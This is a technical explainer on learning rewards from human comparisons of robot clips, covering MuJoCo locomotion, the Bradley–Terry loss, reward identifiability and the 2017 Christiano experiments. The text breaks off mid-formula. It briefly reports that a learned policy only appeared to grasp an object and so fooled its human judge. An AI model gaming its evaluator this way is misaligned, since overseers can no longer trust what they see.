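# Preference learning for tasks people cannot perform: the case of simulated legged locomotion

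## Why can people judge a robot's walk but not supply its joint torques?

Preference learning trains a machine from people's choices between examples of its behaviour. For legged robots, a person watches two short video clips of a robot moving, usually in simulation, and picks the better one. One program fits a scoring rule to many such picks, and another searches for motor commands that score well. The method suits tasks that people can judge but cannot perform, such as walking on a robot's legs. Almost anyone can tell a robot that walks from one that staggers, but nobody can write down how hard each motor should turn at each moment.

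### One simulated robot

Ant is a four-legged robot that exists only in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The non-profit Farama Foundation maintains it as one of a set of standard test tasks. According to the foundation's *Ant* documentation, the robot is 75 cm tall and weighs 911 grams, and each of its four legs has two segments, which makes eight hinges. A motor at each hinge applies a turning force, called the joint torque. Every 0.05 seconds, the simulator takes eight numbers between −1 and 1, one torque command per hinge, and computes where the body goes next.

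The simulator then returns 105 numbers that describe the new situation: the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, the speeds of all these parts and the external forces on them. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps those 105 numbers to the next eight commands. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and commands. A full Ant trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, and contains 8,000 torque values. It ends early if the torso sinks below 20 cm or rises above a metre.

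A reward is a number attached to each time step. Ant's standard reward is a formula that somebody wrote by hand:

reward = 1 (for staying up) + forward speed − 0.5 × (sum of squared commands) − 0.0005 × (sum of squared contact forces)

Suppose the robot moves 5 cm forward in one step, a speed of one metre per second, with all eight commands at 0.5. The squares of the commands add up to 2, so the effort penalty is 1 and the reward is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, minus a small penalty for contact. If every motor ran at full torque, the same 5 cm would earn 1 + 1 − 4 = −2.

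Reinforcement learning uses rewards to find a policy by trial and error. The algorithm runs the current policy with some randomness in the commands, records the resulting rewards, and adjusts the network so that commands with better consequences become more likely. It usually gives distant rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. They trained 4,096 simulated copies of a large quadruped, the Unitree B1, in parallel for about 16 hours. Nobody told the algorithm which torques were correct. It searched for better ones using the reward, which measured how well the robot had performed.

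### How many numbers a walk takes

Ant is one of the smaller problems. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah* and *Humanoid* pages give the joints and time steps of three other standard robots. ANYmal, a real quadruped with twelve motorised joints, provides a comparison with hardware. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) ran their policy for it 50 times a second. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

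| Robot | Joints commanded | Seconds between commands | Commands per second | Numbers per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg, moves in a plane) | 3 | 0.008 | 125 | 375 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs, moves in a plane) | 6 | 0.05 | 20 | 120 |
| Ant (four legs) | 8 | 0.05 | 20 | 160 |
| Humanoid (two legs and two arms) | 17 | 0.015 | about 67 | about 1,133 |
| Twelve-joint quadruped | 12 | 0.02 | 50 | 600 |

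These totals depend partly on the interval a designer chooses between commands. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends 0.01 to 0.1 seconds, and notes that shorter intervals allow more precise movement but require more commands. The totals also overstate the difficulty somewhat, because each command in a smooth walk resembles the one before it. The 600 numbers are hard to supply because each has to fit the state of the body at that instant.

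### Torques and position targets

The MuJoCo tasks take torques directly. Many policies for real quadrupeds put out position targets instead: joint angles that a fast low-level loop converts into torque. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, give the usual conversion, a proportional–derivative controller:

τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

Here τ is the torque, q the joint's current angle, q̇ its speed, and K_p and K_d two fixed gains. The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the second like a damper that resists its motion. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) gives gains of 160 and 4.9 for the thigh and calf joints of a fast-running quadruped. A thigh that is 0.1 radians (about six degrees) short of its target, and moving towards it at one radian per second, therefore receives a torque of 160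 × 0.1 − 4.9 × 1 = 11.1 newton-metres. On that robot the policy runs 50 times a second and the motor loop 1,000 times. On ANYmal the joint loop runs 400 times a second, so the torque can change eight times before the policy issues a new target.

Engineers mostly prefer this arrangement because it makes training easier. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) attributes this to the policy not having to deal with the complexities of the motors, and *GaitSpan* (2026) describes the same conversion as common practice for humanoids. However, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's B1 policy outputs twelve torques directly, and they cite earlier work in which torque policies were more stable on difficult ground. Their simulations do not include a position-based policy, so they do not show which is better for the B1.

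Position targets are easier to picture than torques, but they only partly help a person demonstrate a movement, because the target is not the angle that the joint reaches. With a gain of 160, a motionless joint that carries a load of 16 newton-metres needs a target 0.1 radians away from its actual angle. Somebody who bent the robot's leg into the right pose by hand would supply the pose but not this offset, and without the offset the leg gives way.

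### What stands in the way of a demonstration

The simplest form of imitation learning trains a policy on recordings that pair each state with the command an expert gave in that state. A person cannot make such a recording for a walking robot, for four separate reasons.

People have no ordinary device for commanding all of a robot's joints at once. The two sticks of a gamepad provide only four values. Operators steer quadrupeds with a gamepad by sending forward, sideways and turning velocities, not joint commands. In the system of Han and colleagues, the policy receives that velocity command and computes twelve joint offsets from it, so steering requires the controller that the demonstration was meant to teach. Kadokawa and colleagues add that demonstrators need skill with the robot's interface and a clear idea of the desired movement beforehand, which non-experts seldom have for a quadruped.

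A motion-capture suit can record many joints at once, but the demonstrator's body differs from the robot's, so someone has to decide which movements of one correspond to which movements of the other. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. A human stride doesn't show how Ant should move its fourth leg or how Hopper should move on its only leg. The problem is smaller for a humanoid, but a robot whose limbs differ from a person's in length, weight and strength may still fall over if it copies the person's joint angles exactly.

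People also react too slowly to control a walking robot's joints in real time. The robot stays up by correcting itself, and a policy that issues 50 commands a second can respond within 0.02 seconds when a foot lands early. A person needs roughly 0.2 seconds to react to something seen, by which time the policy has issued ten commands. In simulation, a person can pause the physics and choose each command slowly, but a 50-second Ant trajectory requires a thousand decisions of eight numbers each, and the person still doesn't know what the numbers should be. A finished list of torques would also be of little use, because Ant starts each run from a slightly different random pose, and a list that fits one start will gradually stop matching the robot's motion from another. A policy must also produce suitable commands for states just off the path.

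Suppose, finally, that a good walk is already on film. The torques are still not in the picture. Han and colleagues write the motion of a quadruped as

M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + G(q) − JᵀF = τ

where M stands for the inertia of the body, C for effects of its rotation, G for gravity, F for the forces of the ground on the feet, and Jᵀ for the geometry that turns those forces into torques at the joints. Careful measurement of the film gives the angles q, their speeds q̇ and their accelerations q̈. A model of the robot gives M, C and G. The foot forces F remain unknown, and they can differ while the movement stays the same. A robot standing still on four feet may press its feet outwards against the ground or let them rest. It looks identical in both cases, and its motors are doing different work. (With at most one foot down, and a good model of the body, the ambiguity largely goes away.) Han and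 colleagues do estimate the foot forces of their quadruped without force sensors, with a typical vertical error of 2.7 newtons in simulation. Their method needs the measured motor torques as an input, however, which is exactly what a film of the movement lacks.

None of this makes torques impossible to demonstrate in principle. A program can do it. In *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) the expert is a model predictive controller, software that repeatedly computes good torques for the next short stretch of time from equations of the robot's motion. The training procedure then runs the conversion formula backwards to find the position target that would have caused each torque:

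q_target = q + (τ + K_d q̇) / K_p

The 11.1 newton-metres from the earlier example gives an angle 0.1 radians beyond the present one, as it should. This kind of controller requires someone to model the robot and state the goal mathematically. Where that has been done, the case for asking people to compare clips is weaker.

Preference learning for locomotion assumes only that people cannot demonstrate the control signal, meaning the torque or position target the robot needs in each state. They can sometimes demonstrate the movement itself, by walking in a motion-capture suit or recording a dog, and reinforcement learning can then search for commands that reproduce it. However, there may be nobody who can perform a backward somersault on one leg for such a recording.

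### Recognising without demonstrating

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to handle tasks in which people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. They argued against three alternatives. A hand-written reward formula may capture the intention only roughly, and the algorithm will then optimise the formula at the expense of the intention. Learning from demonstrations does not directly apply to a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. Having a person score the robot's behaviour throughout training would take far too much human time when training requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead asked people for a small number of judgments, learned a reward from them, and used that reward to score the robot's behaviour.

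A person judging a robot's walk has little to do. Christiano and colleagues gave hired contractors a description of one or two sentences and showed them pairs of clips one to two seconds long. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. In that time, a twelve-joint quadruped receiving 50 commands a second would need between 1,800 and 3,000 torque values. The delay does no harm because the clips are recordings, so the robot doesn't need the answer to keep its balance. The judge also doesn't have to choose among the many torque sequences that would produce much the same walk. Reinforcement learning finds one of them in simulation, where thousands of failures are acceptable.

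Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained the B1 on sixteen hand-written reward and penalty terms, and it followed its speed commands well. When they watched the simulation, they noticed that each leg stayed in the air too long at low speeds, probably because one term rewarded time off the ground. They collected no comparisons, but their observation illustrates the asymmetry because they could see a problem in the walk even though neither of them could have supplied the right torques.

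Whether watching is enough depends on the judge. The argument from recognition assumes that everything that matters about the walk is visible in the clip, but the torques are not visible. It also assumes that the judge is consistent in a particular way. Christiano and colleagues define an idealised case in which a person's choices follow a reward function, so the person prefers whichever clip has the larger total reward. Such a person never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They also value a clip as the sum of its moments, so someone who minds a stumble more at the end than at the start departs from the ideal.

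The judge also needs to rank bad walks, which is a different skill from recognising a good one. In the 2017 procedure, the first comparisons come from an untrained policy with random settings, so the judge sees two robots flail and has to say which is closer to walking. Kadokawa and colleagues point out that people struggle to state a preference when both clips are about equally poor, even if the two movements look quite different.

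## How does a choice between two clips train a controller?

A judge's choice between two clips changes a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each time step. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot's policy on those numbers. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe this design as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it.

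### Three processes at once

The 2017 algorithm by Christiano and colleagues runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the current policy moves the simulated robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of the reward predicted by a reward model. The second cuts pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a judge, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or clicks "can't tell". The third refits the reward model to the answers so far and passes the new version back to the first.

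The processes run at the same time, so the robot keeps practising while the judge watches a pair of clips. This saves time, but it means that the reward keeps changing as the policy learns. With this in mind, Christiano and colleagues trained the robots with trust region policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that works from fresh trajectories and limits how far one update can move the policy. They also gave the policy a small bonus for keeping its commands random. Without it, a policy might settle into a shuffle that an early reward model scored well, and never try the longer stride that a later version would score higher.

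The robots' reward model is a small network with two layers of 64 units. It takes what the robot senses at one time step and the command the robot issues, and outputs a single number. Clips in these tasks last 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the robot. For each answer, the program stores the two clips, A and B, and two weights, μ_A and μ_B. If the judge chooses A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the judge calls a tie, both are 0.5. If the judge can't tell, the program discards the pair.

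### From rewards to a predicted choice

Nobody tells the program the correct reward for any time step, so it has no correct rewards to fit. It does have the judge's choices, and it can fit those if it has a rule that turns rewards into predicted choices. The rule starts by adding up the rewards in each clip. For clip A the total is

R_A = r̂(o_1, a_1) + r̂(o_2, a_2) + … + r̂(o_k, a_k)

where r̂ is the reward model, o_t is what the robot senses at step t of the clip, a_t is its command at that step, and k is the number of steps. R_B is the corresponding total for clip B. The predicted probability that the judge prefers A to B is then

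P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where exp(x) means e to the power x. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Only the difference between the totals matters, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts the result of their game. If the reward model gives clip A a total of 3.0 and clip B a total of 2.0, the probability for A is 20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39) = 0.731.

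The training program then adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ [μ_A ln P(A ≻ B) + μ_B ln P(B ≻ A)]

where Σ adds up all the stored pairs and ln is the natural logarithm. An answer that the model thought likely adds little to the loss, and a surprising one adds a lot. To reduce the loss, the program works out its gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if a given predicted reward went up slightly. For every time step in clip A the gradient is P(A ≻ B) − μ_A, and for every time step in clip B it is the same number with the opposite sign. With totals of 3.0 and 2.0, the possible answers give these values:

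| Judge's answer | Loss | Gradient at each step of A | Gradient at each step of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.313 | −0.269 | +0.269 |
| B is better | 1.313 | +0.731 | −0.731 |
| Tie | 0.813 | +0.231 | −0.231 |

Training moves against the gradient, so a negative gradient pushes a reward up. If the judge picks A, the rewards in A tend to rise and those in B tend to fall. If the judge picks B, the push is almost three times as strong, because the model had given A the higher probability.

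Judges also sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is far better. The plain formula gives such slips almost no probability once the totals are far apart. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, which changes the 0.731 to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. The correction makes little difference here, moving the gradient after a choice of A from −0.269 to −0.250, but it matters more when the gap between the totals is large. If the totals are 10 apart and the judge chooses the worse clip, the gradient at each time step is nearly 1 in size under the plain formula and less than 0.001 under the corrected one, so a single slip has little effect on the rewards.

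Most later work kept the assumption of summed rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) found it in nearly all the recent papers it surveyed, and proposed a different model of human choice. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for robot control, still uses the same formula and loss.

### Which moment mattered, and which torque

The gradient of −0.269 is the same at every time step of the chosen clip. If that clip shows a strong push-off followed by a stumble, the update raises the predicted reward for both movements. A single choice therefore doesn't show which moment mattered to the judge.

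Several choices between whole clips can together show how single moments rank. Suppose each clip contains two moments, each of which is a stride, a stumble or standing still, and a clip's value is the sum of the values of its moments. A judge prefers a clip with a stride and a stumble to one with a stumble and standing still. The stumble adds the same amount to both totals, so the stride must be worth more than standing still. The judge also prefers a clip with a stride and standing still to one with a stride and a stumble. Both clips contain a stride, so standing still must be worth more than the stumble.

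Real clips never share exactly the same moment, but the cancelling still roughly works because the same network scores every time step and tends to give similar rewards to similar inputs. A low torso in one clip and a slightly lower torso in another affect many of the same weights. Over hundreds of pairs, the network learns to give more reward to features that appear more often in the chosen clips than in the rejected ones, while features equally common in both gain nothing. The method cannot separate two features that always occur together. If every fast clip is also upright, no number of answers about those clips can show which of the two features the judge likes.

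Short clips are more useful here than complete runs because they give more information about when reward should be given. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that comparisons of complete runs cannot fully determine when in a run the reward is given. A reward model could add a point when a foot lifts and subtract it when the foot lands, and the total for the run would stay the same. A clip that includes the lift but ends before the landing would have a higher total. Such changes to the reward leave the best policy unchanged, but they can make it easier or harder to find.

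Once every time step has a reward, reinforcement learning has to work out which torques led to the good ones. It compares what followed a command with what usually follows from that state:

advantage of a_t = (r̂_t + γ r̂_{t+1} + γ² r̂_{t+2} + …) − V(o_t)

Here r̂_t is the predicted reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and V(o_t) is another network's estimate of the discounted total reward that the policy usually collects from that state. In practice the algorithm also uses V to replace some of the distant rewards, which makes the result less noisy. Christiano and colleagues set γ to 0.995.

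Suppose the robot is in mid-stride and V predicts a total reward of 11. On one run, the policy randomly samples a knee command of 0.6, the foot lands under the body, and the rewards that follow total 14. On another run, it samples 0.2, the robot stumbles, and the rewards total 8. The advantages are +3 and −3, so the algorithm makes 0.6 more likely in that state and 0.2 less likely. One pair of runs is weak evidence because the other joints were also moving differently, but the simulator can supply thousands of pairs.

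Training the policy is easier if the learned reward already reflects each command's later effects. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that this may happen unintentionally. If people judge how good the robot's decisions are, but the program wrongly assumes that they add up rewards, the fitted numbers approximate how much worse each command is than the best possible one. Ideally, the policy could then choose well using only the immediate reward.

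### One bit against 360 torques

A 60-step clip of a robot with six joints contains 360 torque values, and a pair of such clips contains 720. The judge's answer is tiny by comparison. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, put the information in one comparison at no more than one bit, the amount in a fair coin toss. A choice between two clips reaches that limit only if both answers are equally likely beforehand. When the reward model already gives clip A a probability of 0.731, the answer carries 0.84 bits on average, and at 0.95 it carries 0.29. (Allowing ties raises the limit to 1.58 bits, if all three answers are equally likely.)

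OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that training the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip took about 900 bits of feedback from the judge and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The policy set 375 torque values a second, or roughly 95 million in that time.

The 900 answers only had to pick out a reward function from those a small network can represent, and the network's tendency to treat similar states alike narrows the choice further. The answers could not have specified the torques, which the controller learned through trials in the simulator. Every trial showed what a given torque does to the body, without any effort from the judge.

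### What the choices leave open

Even unlimited answers don't fully determine the reward. Adding 5 to a reward model's output at every time step raises the total for each 60-step clip by 300. The difference between any two clips stays the same, so the model still predicts the same choices. Judges' answers about clips of equal length therefore cannot show whether an ordinary step of walking is worth +1 or −4.

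Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if the robot always runs for a fixed time, because every trajectory's total changes by the same amount. It matters when an episode can end early, as Ant's does after a fall. If a steady walk earns 0.2 per step, a full run of 1,000 steps earns 200 and a run that ends in a fall after 20 steps earns 4, ignoring the discount. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward leaves the predicted choices between clips exactly the same, but the full run now earns −300 and the fall −6, so the best policy is to fall over at once.

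Knox and colleagues (2022) report this problem in their own experiments. Summed rewards performed catastrophically in small grid worlds where episodes could end, with both human and computed answers, until the researchers added a stopgap. The same fault affects imitation learning, where the reward comes from demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test for it, a three-state world in which every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards long or short episodes does well in one version and badly in the other. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) used larger tasks. When learned rewards were always positive, every episode ran to the time limit and the policy failed the task. Always-negative rewards worked better where only success could end an episode, but where episodes could end in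 other ways, the policy sometimes ended them without succeeding.

One remedy is to choose the sign of the rewards by hand. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) made all rewards negative for a landing task, because ending the episode there usually meant success. This works, but the knowledge that ending is good comes from the designers rather than the comparisons.

Clips of unequal length can determine the constant. If one clip has 60 steps and the other 40, adding c to every reward changes the difference between their totals by 20c, which changes the predicted choice. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited answers about clips of every possible length, with a known level of noise, determine the reward of every possible step. A person would find such comparisons odd, though, because they would have to count the missing third of the shorter clip as worth exactly zero. In *Influencing Humans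 to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the experimenters added 50 pairs to compensate for the undetermined constant and had a program supply the answers.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their robot tasks, so a fallen robot stays in the simulation until time runs out. The reason they gave was different. Ending an episode when the robot falls gives the policy information even if nobody answers any questions. With any constant positive reward, the policy would learn to stay up to keep collecting it, and the comparisons would get credit for balance that the policy had learned from the simulator's rules. In the modified tasks, the hidden reward used for scoring penalizes falling, and the policy has to learn from the answers that falling is bad.

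The answers determine the scale of the rewards only if the judge is exactly as noisy as the formula assumes. At that noise level, doubling every reward changes the predictions. In the worked example, the difference rises from 1.0 to 2.0, and the probability for clip A rises from 0.731 to 0.881. Zhou and Biyik allow for other noise levels by multiplying each total by a number β, which is higher for a more consistent judge. Doubling the rewards and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so the answers determine only the product of the two.

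A judge's mistakes help show how much better one clip is than another. If the judge picks A over B 73 times in 100, A is better by about 1.0, and if the judge picks it 99 times in 100, the gap is about 4.6. We learn only that A is better from a judge who never errs, and Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices leave the reward's scale undetermined even with unlimited data. In practice, judges rarely see the same pair twice, so the estimated gap depends mostly on the assumed noise. When the judge is a program, its designers can set the noise directly. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales each task's true reward until the average choice probability is 0.9, because otherwise the judge would be nearly perfect on tasks with large rewards and nearly random on tasks with small ones.

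The scale of the rewards affects training, although it does not change which policy is best. The bonus for random commands in the 2017 robot tasks was usually 0.01. If the rewards grew tenfold, the same bonus would count for a tenth as much and the policy would explore less. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which keeps training steady as the reward model changes. These values are only a convention, and in a task where episodes can end early, a mean of zero is no more likely to be right than any other.

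### Which clips to show, and when

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers. The samples are drawn with replacement, so some answers repeat and others are left out. For each model, the program also holds back about 37 per cent of the data for validation. It penalises large weights and adjusts the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A much larger gap would suggest that the model had memorised its training answers. Each model has an arbitrary constant and scale, so the program normalises the three separately before averaging them, which prevents the model with the largest numbers from dominating the average.

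The program also uses the group of models, or ensemble, to choose which pairs of clips to show the judge. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, computes each model's prediction for every pair, and selects the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the judge will prefer clip A. Whichever clip the judge chooses, at least one prediction will be far off, so the pair is worth showing. If all three models had predicted 0.5, the average would be the same, but the judge's answer would be less useful for training because the models already agree that the clips are about equally good.

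Disagreement is still the most common rule of this kind, according to Zhou and Biyik, but it is a rough one. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation themselves, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. They would have preferred to estimate how much each answer was worth. Zhou and Biyik test a rule closer to that, information gain:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

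H is the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. It is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for certainty. The pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has a gain of 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits, and the pair with three predictions of 0.5 has a gain of 0. The two pairs would rank equally under a simpler rule based only on the uncertainty of the average prediction.

Zhou and Biyik compared these three rules across five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty. A scripted judge answered 60 questions in each of twelve tasks, which included Half-Cheetah, Hopper and a two-legged walker. Information gain was the only rule with which all five predicted further choices at least as well as they did with random questions. When the researchers used information gain throughout and trained policies on the learned rewards, all five ended up with similar performance, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing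 questions more carefully produces a better walk.

Other methods use the ensemble differently. *UBP2* (2026) argues that the usual rules mostly ignore how good the clips are, and favours pairs that are both uncertain and promising. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) gives the policy a bonus for reaching states on which the reward models disagree, which steers the robot toward movements the models cannot yet score reliably.

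Timing matters as well, because the robot's behaviour changes during training. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained policy, which is 175 pairs out of a budget of 700. After that, the rate of questions falls in proportion to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of time steps so far. The rate is down to half after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. Early answers are worth more because a bad reward model at the start can send the policy in the wrong direction. The questions cannot stop altogether, since a robot that has learned to walk gets into states that the untrained one never reached. Leike and colleagues found that if the answers ended too early, the reward model had to guess the value of situations that nobody had judged, and sometimes guessed far too high.

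## What did the 2017 experiments on simulated robots show?

Researchers had trained policies from comparisons before 2017, but on much smaller problems than controlling a walking robot. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) used a small simulated robot with eight infrared sensors and two commands, one for turning and one for driving. In each run, the robot drove through a maze for 2,000 steps. A program acting as the judge then ranked the run against earlier ones, preferring runs that got closer to the exit or reached it sooner. Another program fitted a score to the rankings and searched for a policy that would score higher. On average, the robot first reached the exit after 39 ranked runs. A search that used the rankings without a learned score needed 140.

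Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, then looked for a better way to choose which run to show next. They tested it on a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley and on a model of cancer treatment, both controlled by setting a single number at every step. After about 15 rankings, it matched a method that starts from an expert's demonstration. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, needed two rankings on average to balance a pole on a cart and 15 to keep a bicycle upright. They also taught Nao, a 58 cm humanoid, to reach a pose such as a raised hand. That took 10 rankings, but they had reduced the task to 13 possible states and three actions. In one test, on a small grid, the simulated user made more mistakes when the program underestimated the user's competence, because the program then learned more slowly and kept showing poor runs, which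 are harder to compare.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) developed the closest forerunner of the 2017 procedure in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They compared short clips instead of whole runs. The clips lasted about ten steps in most tasks and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in the bicycle task. Both clips in a pair started from the same state. The judge was a program that tended to choose the clip more like a policy the researchers had designed by hand. In the valley task, the learner needed more than 500 random pairs to do as well as it did with 50 carefully chosen ones.

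Wilson and colleagues chose their features by hand, but the program in the 2011 and 2012 papers built its own. Christiano and colleagues' description of the features in this earlier work as hand-coded is therefore only partly right. The program grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each run by the share of time spent in each cluster. The score was a weighted sum of those shares. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that the number of clusters grows exponentially as the clusters become finer. It also grows with the variety of the readings, so a body with as many moving parts as Ant would probably need far more clusters than the program could learn to weight from a few dozen rankings.

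Judging whole runs would also take a person a long time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but needed less than ten times as much human time, because their clips were short.

### Eight tasks with a hidden reward

Christiano and colleagues chose eight standard MuJoCo tasks. In five, a simulated body has to travel. In another, an arm reaches for a target, and the remaining two involve balancing a single or double pole. They included the single pole for comparison with earlier work, whose problems were about as complex. Each task already had a hand-written reward, which they hid from the policy and used to score the result. These tasks don't need preference learning, but the hidden reward gives an exact measure of how much a policy can learn from comparisons alone.

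Some robots learned directly from the true reward. Others learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 answers by a scripted judge, a program that added up the true reward in each of two 1.5-second clips and always picked the clip with the higher total. For each task, one more robot learned from 700 answers by people. At three to five seconds each, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes.

Christiano and colleagues modified the tasks so that a fallen robot stayed in the simulation until time ran out, which prevented early endings from giving the policy hints about falling. They also removed the penalty for large torques, which viewers cannot see. Scores on these modified tasks are not comparable with published scores on the standard tasks.

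The judges did not have to decide for themselves what good movement looks like. Christiano and colleagues gave them written criteria, shortened here:

| Task | What the judge should prefer | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Body moves further right; if roughly tied, body is higher | Contractors |
| Walker (two legs) | Body moves further right; if roughly tied, body is higher | Contractors |
| Swimmer | Body moves right as fast as possible | Contractors |
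| Half-Cheetah | Robot moves right as fast as possible | One of the authors |
| Ant | Robot is upright, or failing that as high as possible; then faster to the right | Contractors |
| Reacher (an arm) | Tip stays close to the target | One of the authors |
| Pendulum | Pole points roughly up | Contractors |
| Double pendulum | Both poles point roughly up, with the cart near the centre | Contractors |

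For most tasks these instructions nearly restate the hidden reward in words. They also settle awkward cases: a Hopper that moves left is worse than one that doesn't move, and a Reacher arm that spends part of the clip near the target and part far away is worse than one that stays at a middling distance throughout. The experiment therefore tests whether people can apply a stated rule to very short clips and whether a robot can learn from the results, but not whether people agree on what makes a good walk without being told what to look for.

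### How close the robots came

With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well on average as robots trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, but their learning was less stable and their results varied more. With 1,400 scripted answers, they did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that an estimate of the reward could work better than the true reward because it may be easier to learn from. The reward model gives positive rewards to any behaviour that high reward usually follows. For example, a Hopper might crouch and then leap forward. The true reward mostly depends on forward speed, so the crouch earns little at the time, and reinforcement learning has to trace the later gain back to it. In the comparisons, the crouch and the leap often appear in the same clip, and the fitting procedure raises the estimated reward of every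 step in a chosen clip, so the crouch gets some credit immediately. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The result with 1,400 answers also comes only from the scripted judge, because people did not supply that many for any of these tasks.

Answers from people were between half as efficient as scripted answers and equally efficient, depending on the task. At the lower end, 700 answers from people trained a robot about as well as 350 from the program. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of five. Training on a learned reward varies enough between runs that some of the difference between tasks could be luck. Some could also come from how the judging was organised. Hopper improved irregularly, which Christiano and colleagues attributed to one contractor who departed from the usual schedule. For Half-Cheetah and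 Reacher, one of the authors did the judging because time was short, so only six of the eight tasks had judges unfamiliar with the robots and the algorithm.

The hidden rewards were also fairly simple polynomials, of at most second degree in the robot's sensor readings. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks, but they used a neural network so that the same method could handle goals with more complicated rewards. The eight tasks are good evidence that comparisons can replace a known, simple reward without taking much human time, but weaker evidence about goals that nobody can write down.

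### Why people did better on Ant

Ant was the exception, with people's answers producing significantly better results than scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to people being told to prefer robots that were standing upright.

The hidden reward also included a bonus for being upright, but the scripted judge added it to the reward for speed, whereas the contractors put posture first. Suppose the bonus is one point per step, and each metre per second of forward speed earns another point per step. In one 30-step clip, Ant stands still on its feet and scores 30. In another of the same length, it slides along on its back at two metres per second and scores 60. The scripted judge picks the second clip, but a contractor who follows the instructions picks the first. The contractor's choice is more useful early in training because a standing robot can go on to learn to walk, while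 a robot that has become good at sliding may have to slow down before it can improve.

The advantage came from a rule the researchers had written. A program could apply the same rule, since the simulator provides the height and tilt of the torso, but Christiano and colleagues report no run in which one did. The Ant result therefore shows the value of putting posture before speed, but it doesn't show that the contractors noticed something in the clips that a program would have missed.

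### A backflip and a one-legged run

Christiano and colleagues then turned to movements for which the simulator had no reward. Using the same settings as before, they trained Hopper to do backflips with 900 comparisons and Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg with 800. Each took less than an hour of judging. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat the movement consistently. The 900 pairs contain 45 minutes of movement, or about 1 per cent of the 70 hours that the policy practised. (Leike and colleagues give a lower figure, about 0.1 per cent, for the method in general.)

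These two movements are closer than the eight benchmark tasks to the situation the method was designed for, but the evidence about them is more limited. The authors, who knew the algorithm well, supplied all the answers themselves. They published videos but reported no success rate, no measurements of the flips' height or smoothness, and no training runs with a different judge. Viewers of the videos also see much the same thing the judge saw, and a movement can look right when it is wrong. In OpenAI's post, for example, a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

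OpenAI's post does include one comparison. Its researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and published the formula:

reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s)

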